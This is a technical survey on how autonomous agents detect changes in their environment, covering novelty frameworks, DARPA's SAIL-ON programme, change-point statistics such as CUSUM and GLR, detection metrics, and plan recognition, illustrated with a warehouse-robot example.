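# Plan Recognition, Anomaly Detection and Fault Diagnosis as Ways of Noticing That an Environment Has Changed

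## What it means for an agent's environment to change

Autonomous agents, such as delivery robots, underwater vehicles and game-playing programs, choose their actions using a model of their surroundings. Engineers write some of these models by hand, as lists of actions and their effects, and learning algorithms fit others to recorded experience. Either way, the model describes the world as it was at a particular time, and the world later changes. A floor gets wet, a supplier switches to another kind of container, or a software update moves a file. An agent that keeps acting on the old model may fail at its task, or do it badly for weeks before anyone finds out why.

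Four families of methods could detect a change in such a case: plan recognition, anomaly detection, monitoring of the agent's own plan, and fault diagnosis. They differ a good deal in which changes they can detect, so we need a precise definition of change before asking which methods would detect one.

### The world and the agent's model of it

Let *w* be the full state of the world and *a* the action that the agent takes. The environment is then a transition function *T* that takes *w* and *a* and returns the next state or, where chance plays a part, the probabilities of the possible next states. For a delivery robot in a warehouse, *w* would include the positions of the robot, the pallets and everything else that moves, along with the condition of the floor. The action "drive forward one metre" leads to a state in which the robot is about a metre further on.

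The agent predicts what its actions will do using a model *M*, which approximates *T*. *M* is called a domain model if it is an explicit description of states, actions and effects for use in planning, and a world model if it is a neural network that has learned to predict the next state or observation. The agent receives an observation *x* = *P*(*w*) rather than *w* itself, where *P* covers the sensors and any processing outside the agent. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) calls *P* the perceptual operator.

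An environment change is a lasting difference between how the world works now and how it worked when the agent's model *M* was built or trained. In the simplest case, *T* changes to another function *T′* while *M* stays the same. *T* can also stay the same while many things appear in the world that *M* does not describe. Many papers call all of these changes "novelty". If the model was slightly wrong from the start, that is ordinary error, because the environment has not changed.

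### Changes, and things that look like them

Langley (2019), in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, defined the problem in a form that later work has kept. An agent starts with expertise, hand-written or learned, that lets it perform acceptably in some range of environments. It then gets limited experience of an environment in which "sudden, unannounced changes degrade performance". Without help from an operator, it has to find out when the change occurred and what revised expertise would make its performance acceptable again. Because experience is limited, Langley sets aside reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), which needs millions of repeated runs that a physical robot without a simulator cannot have. He also assumes that the changes are "reasonably stable", so that revising the model is worthwhile.

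Random noise, one-off events and hidden state that the model allows for can all look to the robot just like a change, but they fall outside this definition. If the wheels sometimes carry the robot 98 centimetres instead of a metre, and *M* already includes that spread, a short move is noise; a change would shift the spread itself. A box that falls into the robot's path is a one-off event if somebody clears it away and the world then works as it did before. The warehouse may also have a fire door that is sometimes shut, which the robot cannot tell until it gets there. If *M* allows for this, finding the door shut updates the robot's belief about the door but not the model.

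The hardest case is a fault in the agent's own body. Langley describes an underwater vehicle that keeps veering to the right, which either a cross current or a misaligned propeller would explain. His scheme covers both, because it counts the effects of an agent's actions on its own body among the processes of the environment. The distinction still matters in practice, because a robot with a worn wheel needs repair and will have the same problem wherever it goes, while a robot on a slippery floor needs a different model of driving.

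A single short metre fits all of these explanations except the fire door. Telling them apart takes time because it requires repeated evidence, so evaluators score a detector on its delay as well as its hits and false alarms.

### Four changes in a warehouse

A made-up example will serve for trying out the methods. A robot carries pallets between a loading dock and the shelves. It has a map, a domain model of driving and lifting, a laser scanner to steer by and a camera. Other robots share the floor; it can see them when they pass but has no access to their orders. It meets four changes:

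- A leak leaves part of the floor wet for weeks. The robot's wheels slip there, and a command to drive a metre yields less than a metre.
- A new kind of pallet comes into use. Its shape appears in none of the images on which the robot's recogniser was trained, and the robot's forks do not always fit its base.
- An aisle closes at the far end of the building, out of the robot's sight. The other robots start taking new routes, some of which lead past it.
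- Painters turn a white wall green. The camera picks up the new colour, but the robot steers by laser and delivers exactly as before.

The green wall is a nuisance change, meaning an environment change that doesn't affect how well the agent does its task. *NovelGym* (2024), a testbed for agents that combine planning and learning, has a similar category beside its "detrimental" and "beneficial" ones. Langley likewise remarks that recolouring a landscape may have no impact on an agent that collects objects there. His problem statement excludes such changes because it covers only those that degrade performance. A detector still encounters them, and an alarm about the paint would stop the robot unnecessarily, even though the wall did change.

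Changes can also be for the better. *NovGrid* (2022), a grid-world testbed, distinguishes barrier novelties, which make the best solutions to a task longer, from shortcut novelties, which make them shorter. The closed aisle is a barrier. If a new aisle had opened instead, the old routes would still work, and the robot could drive them for years without a failure that would prompt a check for changes.

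### Where a change registers

Boult and colleagues ask at which point between the world and the agent a change shows up. Their framework keeps a record *E* of every world state that the agent has been through. A dissimilarity function *D* says how different two states are for the purposes of the task. A state *w′* is a world novelty if even its nearest neighbour in the record is too far away:

min *D*(*w*, *w′*) > δ, taken over all *w* in *E*

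The threshold δ depends on the task. Observation novelty uses the same test with a second function, which compares only the output of the perceptual operator. Agent novelty depends on the agent's internals and occurs when the agent either cannot match the observation to any state it knows or assigns it to a special state reserved for novel inputs.

The three kinds of novelty do not always occur together in the warehouse. The new pallet is novel in the world and in the camera image, but if the recogniser labels it as the nearest familiar pallet, there is no agent novelty. Boult and colleagues call this case "ignored". The closed aisle is at first "imperceptible", because the agent cannot distinguish two worlds that differ only in a region its sensors have not covered. The rerouted traffic does reach the sensors. Each passing robot may look ordinary on its own, but the pattern is new, and observation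 novelty in the framework includes such shifts in distribution. A smear on the camera lens produces a "faux" novelty, where the observation is new but the world is not.

Under this framework, only an oracle with access to the whole record and the true dissimilarity function could establish that a world state is novel, so the agent has to rely on an approximation. Whether a state counts as novel also depends on the choice of *D*. The green wall is novel under a measure that compares pixels, but not under one that compares delivery routes.

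Boult and colleagues use CartPole as their worked example, a standard control problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent observes four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed), but not gravity, the pole's length or the force of its own push. They built a near-optimal agent that simulates one step ahead, and put it in worlds whose hidden values differed from the ones it assumed. When the true force of the push was different, the agent's predictions were wrong, and the errors grew with the difference. Its performance barely changed, except when the push was too weak to help or strong enough to knock the pole over. A steady sideways force on the cart, by contrast, did hurt performance.

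This is an awkward result for anyone who wants to use prediction error as an alarm. The altered push is a nuisance change in the sense given above, and yet it is a change in the dynamics, with real and measurable prediction errors. Fresh paint is the easy kind of nuisance. (Boult and colleagues use the word differently. Their "nuisance novelty" is one where the loss from the agent's choices looks significantly different when judged from the full world and from the observations. Their "managed novelty", which has minimal effect on performance, is closer to the meaning here.)

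### Changed rules and changed starting points

Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, characterize novelty without reference to the agent. They object that if novelty depends on an agent's experience, two agents can never face the same novelty unless their histories are identical, so they can't be compared fairly. Boult and colleagues had already made an opposing objection, that any written list of transformations is itself a closed world, so a theory built on one must be incomplete. Both objections hold, but they matter for different tasks, since a fair test needs a change that is the same for every agent tested, while an agent can only raise an alarm relative to what it expected.

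Molineaux and colleagues divide an environment into two parts. The domain contains the dynamics, meaning the actions, events and continuous processes and their effects. The scenario generator draws the starting states and sets how performance is measured. R-transformations alter the dynamics, and they list 30 of these, such as adding a precondition to an action or removing an event. T-transformations alter the generator. In a warehouse, if wet concrete changes what "drive forward" does, that is an R-transformation. If the warehouse starts sending most of its orders from the far dock, that is a T-transformation, because the mix of jobs has changed but every drive and lift still works as the model predicts.

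An agent can detect changed dynamics from a single transition, which consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. It may need many episodes to detect a change in the mix of starting points, because that change may not show in any one transition.

The boundary between the two categories can depend on how the environment is programmed. Molineaux and colleagues describe a grid world in which mud slows rovers down by an amount that the scenario generator draws. Stickier mud would therefore be a T-transformation there, but another programmer might have written the slowdown into the dynamics. They concede that such design choices can move a change from one category to another. They also note that their language cannot express what an agent is able to observe, so it cannot describe a robot that loses its satellite positioning.

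### The eight types of the SAIL-ON programme

Both frameworks were partly products of a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded from 2019 to 2023. Its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defined novelty as a violation of implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions. The call included a ranked list of change types, which DARPA described as a prototype and expected to be wrong in places. After several revisions, the list had eight types. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten teams built agents and six built tests. The two groups were kept separate because designers would already anticipate any changes they had devised themselves. The chess examples in this section come from the same paper.

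| Type | What is new | Example from chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Kinds or attributes of things without goals | The board gains columns |
| Agents | Kinds or attributes of things with goals | The opponent plays a new opening |
| Actions | Behaviour of other agents | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Static relations between several entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares |
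| Interactions | Behaviour that affects several entities | Capturing a piece also costs the agent a piece |
| Environment | Features that belong to no particular entity | All pieces shift forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | Objectives of other agents | Winning requires capturing one piece of each type |
| Events | Series of state changes that no agent directly brings about | Captured pieces return after a delay |

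The new pallet is an object change. The wet floor is an "environment" change, a type that may affect only part of the space. The aisle closure is harder to classify because a change and the evidence for it can be of different types. The closure alters how places connect, which makes it a relation change, but the robot sees other robots driving differently, which belongs under "actions".

The green wall shows another difference between the informal and formal definitions. Informally, a new colour is a new attribute of an object. The formal version by Molineaux and colleagues counts a new attribute only if it plays some part in the dynamics or in the measure of performance, so it excludes the paint. It also excludes another pallet of a familiar kind. The labels are best treated as a checklist for testers, especially since Holder and colleagues report that working out the character of a change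 did little to help agents adapt to it.

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) applies the same framing to agents built on large language models. Singh and colleagues tested seven models on command-line tasks. They kept the instruction and grading script fixed and changed only the environment, for instance by making a folder read-only when a successful run had relied on writing to it. On one set of 140 task pairs, the average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. The agents often came across evidence of the change but failed to work out its cause. The test includes only changes that broke the original solution, so it doesn't measure how often agents raise false alarms over harmless ones.

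### What the methods compare

*Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (Langley, 2022) describes the step at which an agent could notice a change. The agent keeps what it infers from perception separate from what its model predicted, and looks for differences between the two. The four families make this comparison using different kinds of information.

Plan recognition compares other agents' actions with a plan library, a fixed list of plans they might be following. Anomaly detection compares new observations or transitions with those from before the change, and gives each an anomaly score for how far it departs from them. Plan monitoring compares the state the agent observes at each step with the state its own plan predicted. Fault diagnosis compares observations with a model of how the parts of a system should behave, and searches for components or assumptions whose failure would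 make the model consistent with the observations.

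## Detection rates, false alarms and delay

A method in any family can produce a number from its comparison, such as the anomaly score of a camera image, and raise an alarm when that number passes a threshold. A low threshold catches more changes but also raises more false alarms from noise, while a high one delays detection. The limits on how good this tradeoff can be apply to every method.

### From a score to an alarm

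In the wet-floor example, the robot measures how far short it fell after each command to drive a metre, then divides that shortfall by the usual standard deviation. On a dry floor, these scaled shortfalls have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If water raises the mean to 1 without changing the variance, and each metre is independent of the one before, the detection rate, false alarm rate and delay can be calculated from the normal distribution.

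The simplest detector checks one metre at a time. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags 69% of the metres on the wet floor and 31% of those on the dry floor, and that many false alarms would make the robot useless. Raising the threshold to about 3.7 cuts false alarms to one in 10,000 metres, but the detector then flags only 0.3% of the wet metres, so the robot would drive about 300 metres on the wet floor before raising an alarm.

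The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen changed case scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the shortfalls give 0.76. AUC is useful for comparing methods because it doesn't depend on a single threshold, but this also means it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. Two detectors with the same AUC can have very different detection rates at a false alarm rate of one in 10,000. AUC also doesn't measure how long a detector takes to notice a change.

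### The total variation limit

Any detector, however elaborate, divides the possible observations into those that set off the alarm and those that don't. Let *P*₀ be the distribution of the agent's observations before the change, *P*₁ the distribution afterwards, and *A* the set that triggers the alarm. The detection rate is *P*₁(*A*) and the false alarm rate is *P*₀(*A*). The total variation distance, TV, is the largest value that *P*₁(*A*) − *P*₀(*A*) can take for any choice of *A*. It follows that

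detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV(*P*₀, *P*₁)

For a single shortfall, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.38, which equals the gap between the 69% detection rate and the 31% false alarm rate. TV is the largest gap any test can achieve, so no other way of processing that one measurement could improve on the gap given by the simple threshold of 0.5.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies this limit to telling machine-written text from human text. It starts from Le Cam's lemma, by which the false alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least 1 − TV. A test on the likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, reaches that bound. The limit also caps the AUC at 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, so a TV of 0.1 allows an AUC of at most 0.595.

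More observations raise the cap, because the same inequality applies to a sequence of *n* observations and the TV between sequences grows with *n*. For ten metres of wet floor it is 0.89. Chakraborty and colleagues show that it approaches 1 exponentially fast for independent samples, and that the number of samples needed is on the order of 1/TV². Fewer can be enough when a change produces something that never occurred before. If one camera image in ten shows the new pallet, and the robot can reliably tell it from every familiar kind, TV is 0.1 and 1/TV² is 100, but about ten images are enough.

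They conclude that detection is always possible with enough samples, as long as the two distributions are not identical. That condition is mild for text but can easily fail for an agent, because the agent's own behaviour determines what it observes. While the closed aisle is out of sight and the traffic hasn't yet changed, the robot's observations have the same distribution as before. TV is then 0 for any number of observations, and every method's detection rate equals its false alarm rate, which is no better than guessing. Only the rerouted traffic raises TV above 0. If a new aisle had opened and no other robot used it, our robot would have to drive somewhere new to find out.

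The limit does not indicate whether a change matters. The green wall alters nearly every image that shows it, so a detector using camera images could flag it almost without error.

### Acting so that a change can show

Research on bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly picks from several options with unknown payoffs, has dealt with a simple form of this problem. A standard algorithm, UCB, picks the option whose payoff could plausibly be the highest, so it rarely returns to options that look inferior. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018) points out that UCB is therefore slow to detect changes in those options. It proposes spending a fixed fraction of the steps sampling all options equally. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) argues that such forced exploration is necessary with most good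 bandit algorithms, and supports this with experiments.

However, if all the options change at the same moment, the agent can detect the change on whichever one it is using. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) credits this observation to Mukherjee and Maillard. For example, a worn wheel would be detectable on any route.

Exploring to detect a change reduces reward. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, criticised earlier detectors for following a prescribed policy and waiting passively for evidence, and showed that ignoring the trade-off between reward and detection can lose a lot of reward in the long run. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, give an example from inventory control. Keeping the stock full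 at all times detects a change in demand fastest, presumably because a shopkeeper who sells out can't see how much more customers wanted, but it doesn't earn the most.

*Learning Where to Look* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) examines how an agent that can watch only one of several data streams at each step can explore less wastefully. Its procedures concentrate on the most informative streams while controlling false alarms, and they outperformed existing methods in simulations. The main version assumes that the agent knows the distributions before and after the change.

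### Adding up the evidence: CUSUM

A detector that looks at one metre at a time throws away everything it measured earlier. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total instead:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + log *p*₁(*x*ₜ)/*p*₀(*x*ₜ)), with an alarm when *S*ₜ ≥ *h*

Here *p*₀ is the density of an observation before the change and *p*₁ is its density afterwards. An observation adds to the total if it is more likely under *p*₁ than under *p*₀, and subtracts from it if it is less likely. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps the total from becoming negative during a long quiet period, so later evidence of a change does not first have to bring it back up to 0.

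For the shortfalls, the logarithm is *x* − 0.5, so the total moves down by 0.5 a metre on average on a dry floor, staying near 0, and climbs by 0.5 a metre on average on the wet floor. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that with a threshold of *h*, the average time to a false alarm is at least *e*ʰ steps. Setting *h* to the natural logarithm of 10,000, about 9.2, is therefore enough to allow no more than one false alarm per 10,000 steps on average. This bound is conservative, and a somewhat lower threshold would do. On the wet floor, the total takes about 18 metres to reach 9.2, compared with about 300 metres for the detector without a memory.

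A longer quiet period adds little delay. Limiting false alarms to one per million steps requires an *h* of 13.8, which raises the delay to about 28 metres.

The average climb after the change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of *p*₁ from *p*₀, which measures how much evidence an observation carries on average. The delay is roughly *h* divided by this divergence. In the setting of Chen and colleagues, the evidence comes from transitions, so the divergence and the delay both depend on which actions the agent takes.

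*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) states the classical result that CUSUM has the smallest worst-case average delay of all rules whose average time to a false alarm is at least as long as its own. In the worst case, the change comes at the least favorable moment and follows the least favorable data.

How long a quiet period to choose depends on how much is lost through each kind of error. Dahlin, Bose and Veeravalli (2022), in *Controlling a Markov Decision Process with an Abrupt Change*, study an agent that has one policy for the old world and one for the new, and switches when the alarm sounds. Under their approximations, the expected loss is the sum of two terms. The first is the expected number of steps by which the alarm is early, times the extra loss per step from using the new policy in the old world. The second is the expected number of steps by which it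 is late, times the extra loss per step from using the old policy in the new world. For a nuisance change such as the green wall, the extra loss per step in the second term is zero, so the robot loses nothing by never raising the alarm.

### Changes that nobody modelled

CUSUM needs *p*₁, and an agent facing an unforeseen change doesn't have it. Suppose the leak is smaller and the average shortfall moves to 0.4, while the robot still uses the rule built for a shift of 1. The average step is then 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the total still drifts downward even though the floor has changed. An alarm will come only when chance pushes the total up against the drift. A standard approximation for normal data puts the average wait at about 245 metres with *h* at 9.2, and about 800 with *h* at 13.8.

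The sign of the drift depends on whether the truth is closer, in KL divergence, to *p*₁ or to *p*₀. *An CUSUM Test with Observation-Adjusted Control Limits in Change Detection* (2023) uses this sign to divide possible changes into large, medium and small. The average time to an alarm grows in proportion to the threshold for large changes, with its square for medium ones, and exponentially for small ones. Here the medium case is a shift of exactly 0.5. A change in the opposite direction is even harder to detect. If a new floor coating made the robot overshoot by 1, the total would drop by an average of 1.5 per metre, and the rule would be less likely to raise an alarm than on an unchanged floor.

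The usual answer is the generalized likelihood ratio, or GLR. Instead of fixing *p*₁ in advance, it takes a family of densities *p*_θ and picks whichever member fits the recent data best:

*G*ₜ = max Σ log *p*_θ(*x*ᵢ)/*p*₀(*x*ᵢ), summed from *i* = *k* to *t*, with the maximum over all starting points *k* and all θ

When θ is the unknown average shortfall, its best fit is the average shortfall since *k*. The sum then becomes the square of the total shortfall since *k*, divided by twice the number of metres. A shift of 0.4 in either direction now adds 0.08 a metre on average, so the statistic reaches 9.2 after roughly 115 metres.

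This flexibility has drawbacks. The threshold has to be higher for the same false alarm rate, because taking a maximum over many values of θ gives noise more chances to look like a change. The GLR also needs more computation, because it generally has to go back over past observations for every possible starting point, whereas CUSUM stores a single number. Lai's window-limited version, which *Quickest Change Detection with Post-Change Density Estimation* (2023) describes, keeps only the most recent observations, but its performance guarantee requires a window longer than the delay for the change being detected. A 50-metre window would collect only about 4 units of evidence for the 0.4 shift, well short of 9.2.

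The last drawback matters most for unforeseen changes. Somebody still has to write down the family of distributions. That is easy for an average shortfall, but for the new pallet those distributions would have to be over camera images, including images of pallets that nobody has seen.

*Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) lists two alternatives to maximising over the family, which are averaging over it and designing the rule for its least favourable member. The second keeps CUSUM's simplicity. In the example, it means building the rule for the smallest shift worth catching. A rule built for a shift of 0.4 takes about 115 metres to detect that shift and about 29 to detect a shift of 1, compared with 18 for the rule built for 1. This approach still requires deciding in advance which changes are too small to matter and in which direction changes will go.

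Another option is to monitor something simpler than the observations. Chen and colleagues apply a CUSUM to the agent's reward, because tracking a full model of the transitions soon becomes intractable. They estimate the mean and standard deviation of the reward during a quiet period. To detect a rise, the rule adds up how far each reward exceeds the old mean plus a tolerance. A mirrored rule detects a fall, and neither rule requires *p*₁. A robot that monitored its deliveries per hour this way would ignore the green wall, but it would also miss any change that had not yet affected its deliveries. If the reward is calculated from the transitions, the total variation distance between the old and new reward distributions can never exceed the distance between the old and new transition distributions.

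### How SAIL-ON scored its detectors

The SAIL-ON evaluators measured detection in trials. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describe the procedure for Monopoly. An agent plays a tournament of, say, 40 games, with a novelty introduced from the tenth game on. The starting point varies, and the agent's developers don't know it. The agent sends a yes-or-no signal when it is confident that it has detected the novelty. Some novelties are obvious, such as extra dice, and others are statistically subtle, such as a biased die.

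Holder and colleagues list the programme's three detection measures, shown here with AUC for comparison.

| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Share of trials with an alarm after the change and none before it | Delay; whether a failed trial had a false alarm or no alarm |
| FP | Share of trials with at least one alarm before the change | How many false alarms there were |
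| FN-CDT | Average number of instances (games or levels) between the change and the alarm, in correctly detected trials only | Trials in which the agent missed the change |
| AUC | Chance that a changed case scores higher than an unchanged one | Delay; the choice of threshold |

FN-CDT can be misleading on its own. A detector that catches only the most obvious changes, but catches them immediately, will have an excellent FN-CDT and a poor CDT.

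A less obvious weakness of CDT is that the same detector tends to score lower when the change comes later. Suppose a detector has a 2% chance of a false alarm in each episode, independent of the other episodes. Its chance of getting through 50 episodes without a false alarm is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If the change comes after episode 50, its CDT cannot exceed that figure, even if it catches every change instantly. With ten episodes before the change, the limit would be about 82%. Keeping 95% of trials free of false alarms for 50 episodes would require a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per episode.

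The same arithmetic applies to CUSUM. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that, for rules of this kind, the time to a false alarm is approximately exponentially distributed. A rule that averages one false alarm per 10,000 steps therefore has about a 10% chance of raising one in the first 1,000 steps and a 63% chance in the first 10,000.

### The case against accuracy, precision and recall

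Pinto, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, proposed CDT and the delay measure because they found the standard measures misleading for this task. Accuracy is the share of instances that the agent labels correctly as before or after the change. Precision is the share of its "changed" labels that are right, and recall is the share of changed instances that it labels as changed. All three ignore the order of the instances, although a trial is a sequence with one change in it.

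The scores therefore depend on how long each phase lasts. Pinto and colleagues ran two agents on 18 novelties in a clone of the video game Angry Birds, with 50 trials for each novelty. Every trial had 10 to 20 ordinary levels followed by 100 changed ones, so an agent that signalled a change from the first level onward would have an accuracy between 83% and 91%. Its balanced accuracy, which weights the two phases equally, would be 0.5, the same as for an agent that never signals. Pinto and colleagues argue that always signalling and never signalling should both score 0, since neither detects the change.

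A false alarm just before the change also hardly affects the score, while an earlier one lowers it more. The agent has no information about how many ordinary levels are left, so Pinto and colleagues consider all false alarms in a trial equally bad. On one novelty, both agents had an accuracy of 0.93 and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.96, but one had raised a false alarm in 16% of its trials and the other in none.

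Late detection produces the opposite distortion. Two other cases both had an accuracy of 0.35 and a recall of 0.29, but CDT was 44% in one and 74% in the other. Precision is undefined for a trial in which the agent never signals a change, because there are no "changed" labels to check. This happened even with an agent that detected the change correctly in 96% of trials.

These cases make a good argument against the standard measures. The claim that CDT is independent of the number of ordinary levels is weaker. That number isn't in the formula, but the 2% example shows that it affects a detector's expected score. The number of changed levels also affects it. An agent that ignores the game and has a 2% chance of signalling at each level would have a CDT of about 64% if the length of the first phase varied evenly between 10 and 20 levels. A real agent in the experiment scored 54% on one novelty.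 CDT means little without the false positive figure, which distinguishes these two agents. The random agent would raise a false alarm in about 26% of trials, while the real agent raised none.

Pinto and colleagues also considered a curve that plots delay against the false alarm rate, which researchers use to evaluate disease surveillance. They set it aside because they cared only whether a trial contained a false alarm, not how often false alarms occur. That choice suits a trial that has one change and ends soon after it. A warehouse robot that runs for years is bound to raise some false alarms, and its operators need to know how many to expect in a month and how late the true alarms will be.

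## Plan recognition: noticing change through the behaviour of others

The rerouted traffic is our robot's only evidence that the far aisle has closed. A single robot in an unusual place may have an unusual task, so our robot must infer the other robots' goals before it can judge whether the environment has changed.

Plan recognition means inferring another agent's goal or plan from its actions. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, contrast it with methods that only predict what an agent will do next. They note that a recognised plan often gives a less precise prediction, because it may leave the order of some steps open. This weakens any alarm based on plans, since an agent's actions are less likely to contradict a plan that permits many orders. Most methods in their survey are for "keyhole" recognition, where the observed agent is unaware of the observer.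 This fits the warehouse, where the other robots have no reason to hide or advertise what they are doing.

Researchers built plan recognition methods to infer what an agent is trying to do. As a by-product, these methods raise an alarm about the environment when none of the available explanations fits the agent's behaviour.

### Matching actions to a plan library

Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka (2005), in *Fast and Complete Symbolic Plan Recognition*, store the plan library as a graph. Top-level plans branch from a single root and break down into smaller and smaller steps. Separate links show which steps may follow which. Each step also has conditions on what an observer can see. For a robot soccer player to be kicking at goal, for example, the ball must be visible and close enough, and the goal must be within shooting distance.

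For every new observation, the recogniser first finds the steps whose conditions match. A decision tree that branches on the observed features does this without checking the whole library. The recogniser then marks each matching step with the current time and works up towards the root, marking the parents. A mark survives only if it makes sense after the previous observation, which it can do in three ways:

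- the same step had a mark one moment earlier, so the agent is still doing it
- a step that leads into this one had a mark one moment earlier
- nothing has to come before this step, so the agent could be starting a new plan

Finally, the recogniser removes marks from parents that have no marked child. Each marked path from the root to the lowest level is one explanation of what the agent is doing now.

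In the soccer example, the top-level plans are to defend, attack and score, and scoring can only follow attacking. The player first moves into position, which matches four places in the plan library. The recogniser rules out two of them because they require earlier steps that it did not observe. The remaining two are positioning in defence and positioning in attack. Next the player turns, which fits six paths. Then it kicks, and kicking occurs only under scoring. The player must therefore have been attacking before the kick, so the recogniser can also discard the defensive explanations of the first two observations.

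If the kick had been the first observation, these rules would have left no marks. A library-based recogniser can use an empty set like this as an alarm, but the alarm is only trustworthy if the algorithm never misses a valid explanation because it searched too little. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka's algorithm has this property, which is what "complete" means in their title. Some earlier recognisers commit to one explanation at a time, so when they fail to explain an action, it might only mean that they had chosen the wrong candidate.

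The observed agent may abandon a plan at any moment and start another, so the recogniser has to accept any opening step at any time. This limits the use of an empty set of explanations as an alarm. If the library doesn't put steps in order, every step is an opening step, and any sequence of familiar actions has an explanation. In the 2005 experiments, which used simulated observations, the algorithm ruled out on average more than half of the explanations that an older recogniser without a memory kept, but it ruled out none of them when the libraries were unordered. All the simulated sequences were valid, so the experiments didn't measure how well an empty set detects anything.

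In the closed-aisle example, the library therefore has to contain whole routes. If it only lists "drive along an aisle" and "turn at a junction", everything the rerouted robots do still matches it.

### Measured results on people's movements

Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka later tested anomaly detection itself in *Keyhole Adversarial Plan Recognition for Recognition of Suspicious and Anomalous Behavior*. Their plan library contains only normal behaviour, and the system reports an anomaly when no path through the library fits the observed behaviour. They applied it to surveillance, where there are many examples of normal movement but few of attacks.

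They built the library from recorded movements. A learning algorithm divides the floor into square cells and stores each training trajectory as a sequence of cells. Because people rarely walk in exactly the same place twice, each cell overlaps its neighbours by an adjustable margin. The wider the margin, the larger a deviation must be before the method flags it. The margin therefore acts as a threshold, which the method otherwise lacks because its output is only yes or no. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka point out that there is no generally accepted way to measure how badly observations fail to match a library.

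The first experiments used video clips from CAVIAR, a European project that recorded people walking and standing around and labelled their positions by hand. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka chose three walking paths: one they treated as normal, one that curved away from it towards the end, and one on which the person turned back. They made 100 copies of each and added random errors of about 11 centimetres to imitate a camera tracker. They built the library from 100 noisy copies of the normal path, with cells 55 centimetres wide.

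For the path that curved away, precision and recall were both 1 at margins from 11 to 15 centimetres. However, at margins up to about 12 centimetres, the average alarm came before the person had left the normal path. Such an early alarm counts as a success for precision and recall, but not for CDT. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka also reported the timing of alarms, which was best at a margin of 16 centimetres, where 1% came too early and 1% too late. This corresponds to a CDT of about 98%. For the U-turns, with a margin of 15 centimetres, precision was 1 throughout and recall reached 1 about two and a half seconds after the turn.

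These figures are excellent, but the problem was easy because "normal" behaviour consisted only of noisy copies of one path taken by one person. A warehouse has hundreds of routes.

A set of 164 trajectories from a commercial tracker, all normal, gave a better test of whether a library can be complete. In each of ten rounds, Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka learned a library from about nine tenths of the trajectories and tested it on the rest. The false alarm rate averaged 2.4%, or four of the 164 trajectories. All four were ordinary walks missing from the library. At that rate, a robot that saw 200 others pass each day would raise nearly five false alarms daily.

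The detection rate on the tracker data is much less certain, because there were only two abnormal cases. One was a U-turn, tested against a library of 18 trajectories, and the other was a person standing still for a long time, tested against a library of 151. The system flagged both. Detecting the second required the library to include how long people stay in a place, because the person's location was normal.

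### Recognition by planning

Writing a plan library by hand takes a lot of work, and any plan the author forgets can later cause a false alarm. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, removed the need for a library. Their recogniser uses a domain model and a list of candidate goals to generate plans as required. A goal explains the observations if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the order they were observed.

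A planner can check this by finding, for each goal, the lowest cost of reaching it and the lowest cost of reaching it with the observed actions included. If the two costs are equal, the goal stays in the set. In one example, an agent starts in room A and could be heading for room C, I or K. An observer sees it move from A to B and later from F to G. Lowest-cost routes to I and K can include both moves, but no lowest-cost route to C can, so C is removed from the set. If C had been the only candidate, the set would have been empty, which would have triggered an alarm.

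This approach also works with plan libraries. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016) translates a plan library into a planning domain, so the planner can produce only plans the library allows.

An empty set of goals is a poor alarm, though, because the test assumes perfectly rational agents, and real ones wander. The follow-up paper, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), gives the example of an agent that crosses an 11 by 11 grid towards one of six goals. The agent reaches its goal by a roundabout path that fits no optimal plan for any of the six. The 2009 definition therefore rules out every goal, although nothing about the world or the goals is unusual.

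The faster approximate versions from 2009 have the opposite problem. They select whichever goals account for the largest number of observed actions. Some goal always comes top, even if its plan accounts for hardly any of them, so the set is never empty. (The number of actions left unexplained could serve as an anomaly score instead.)

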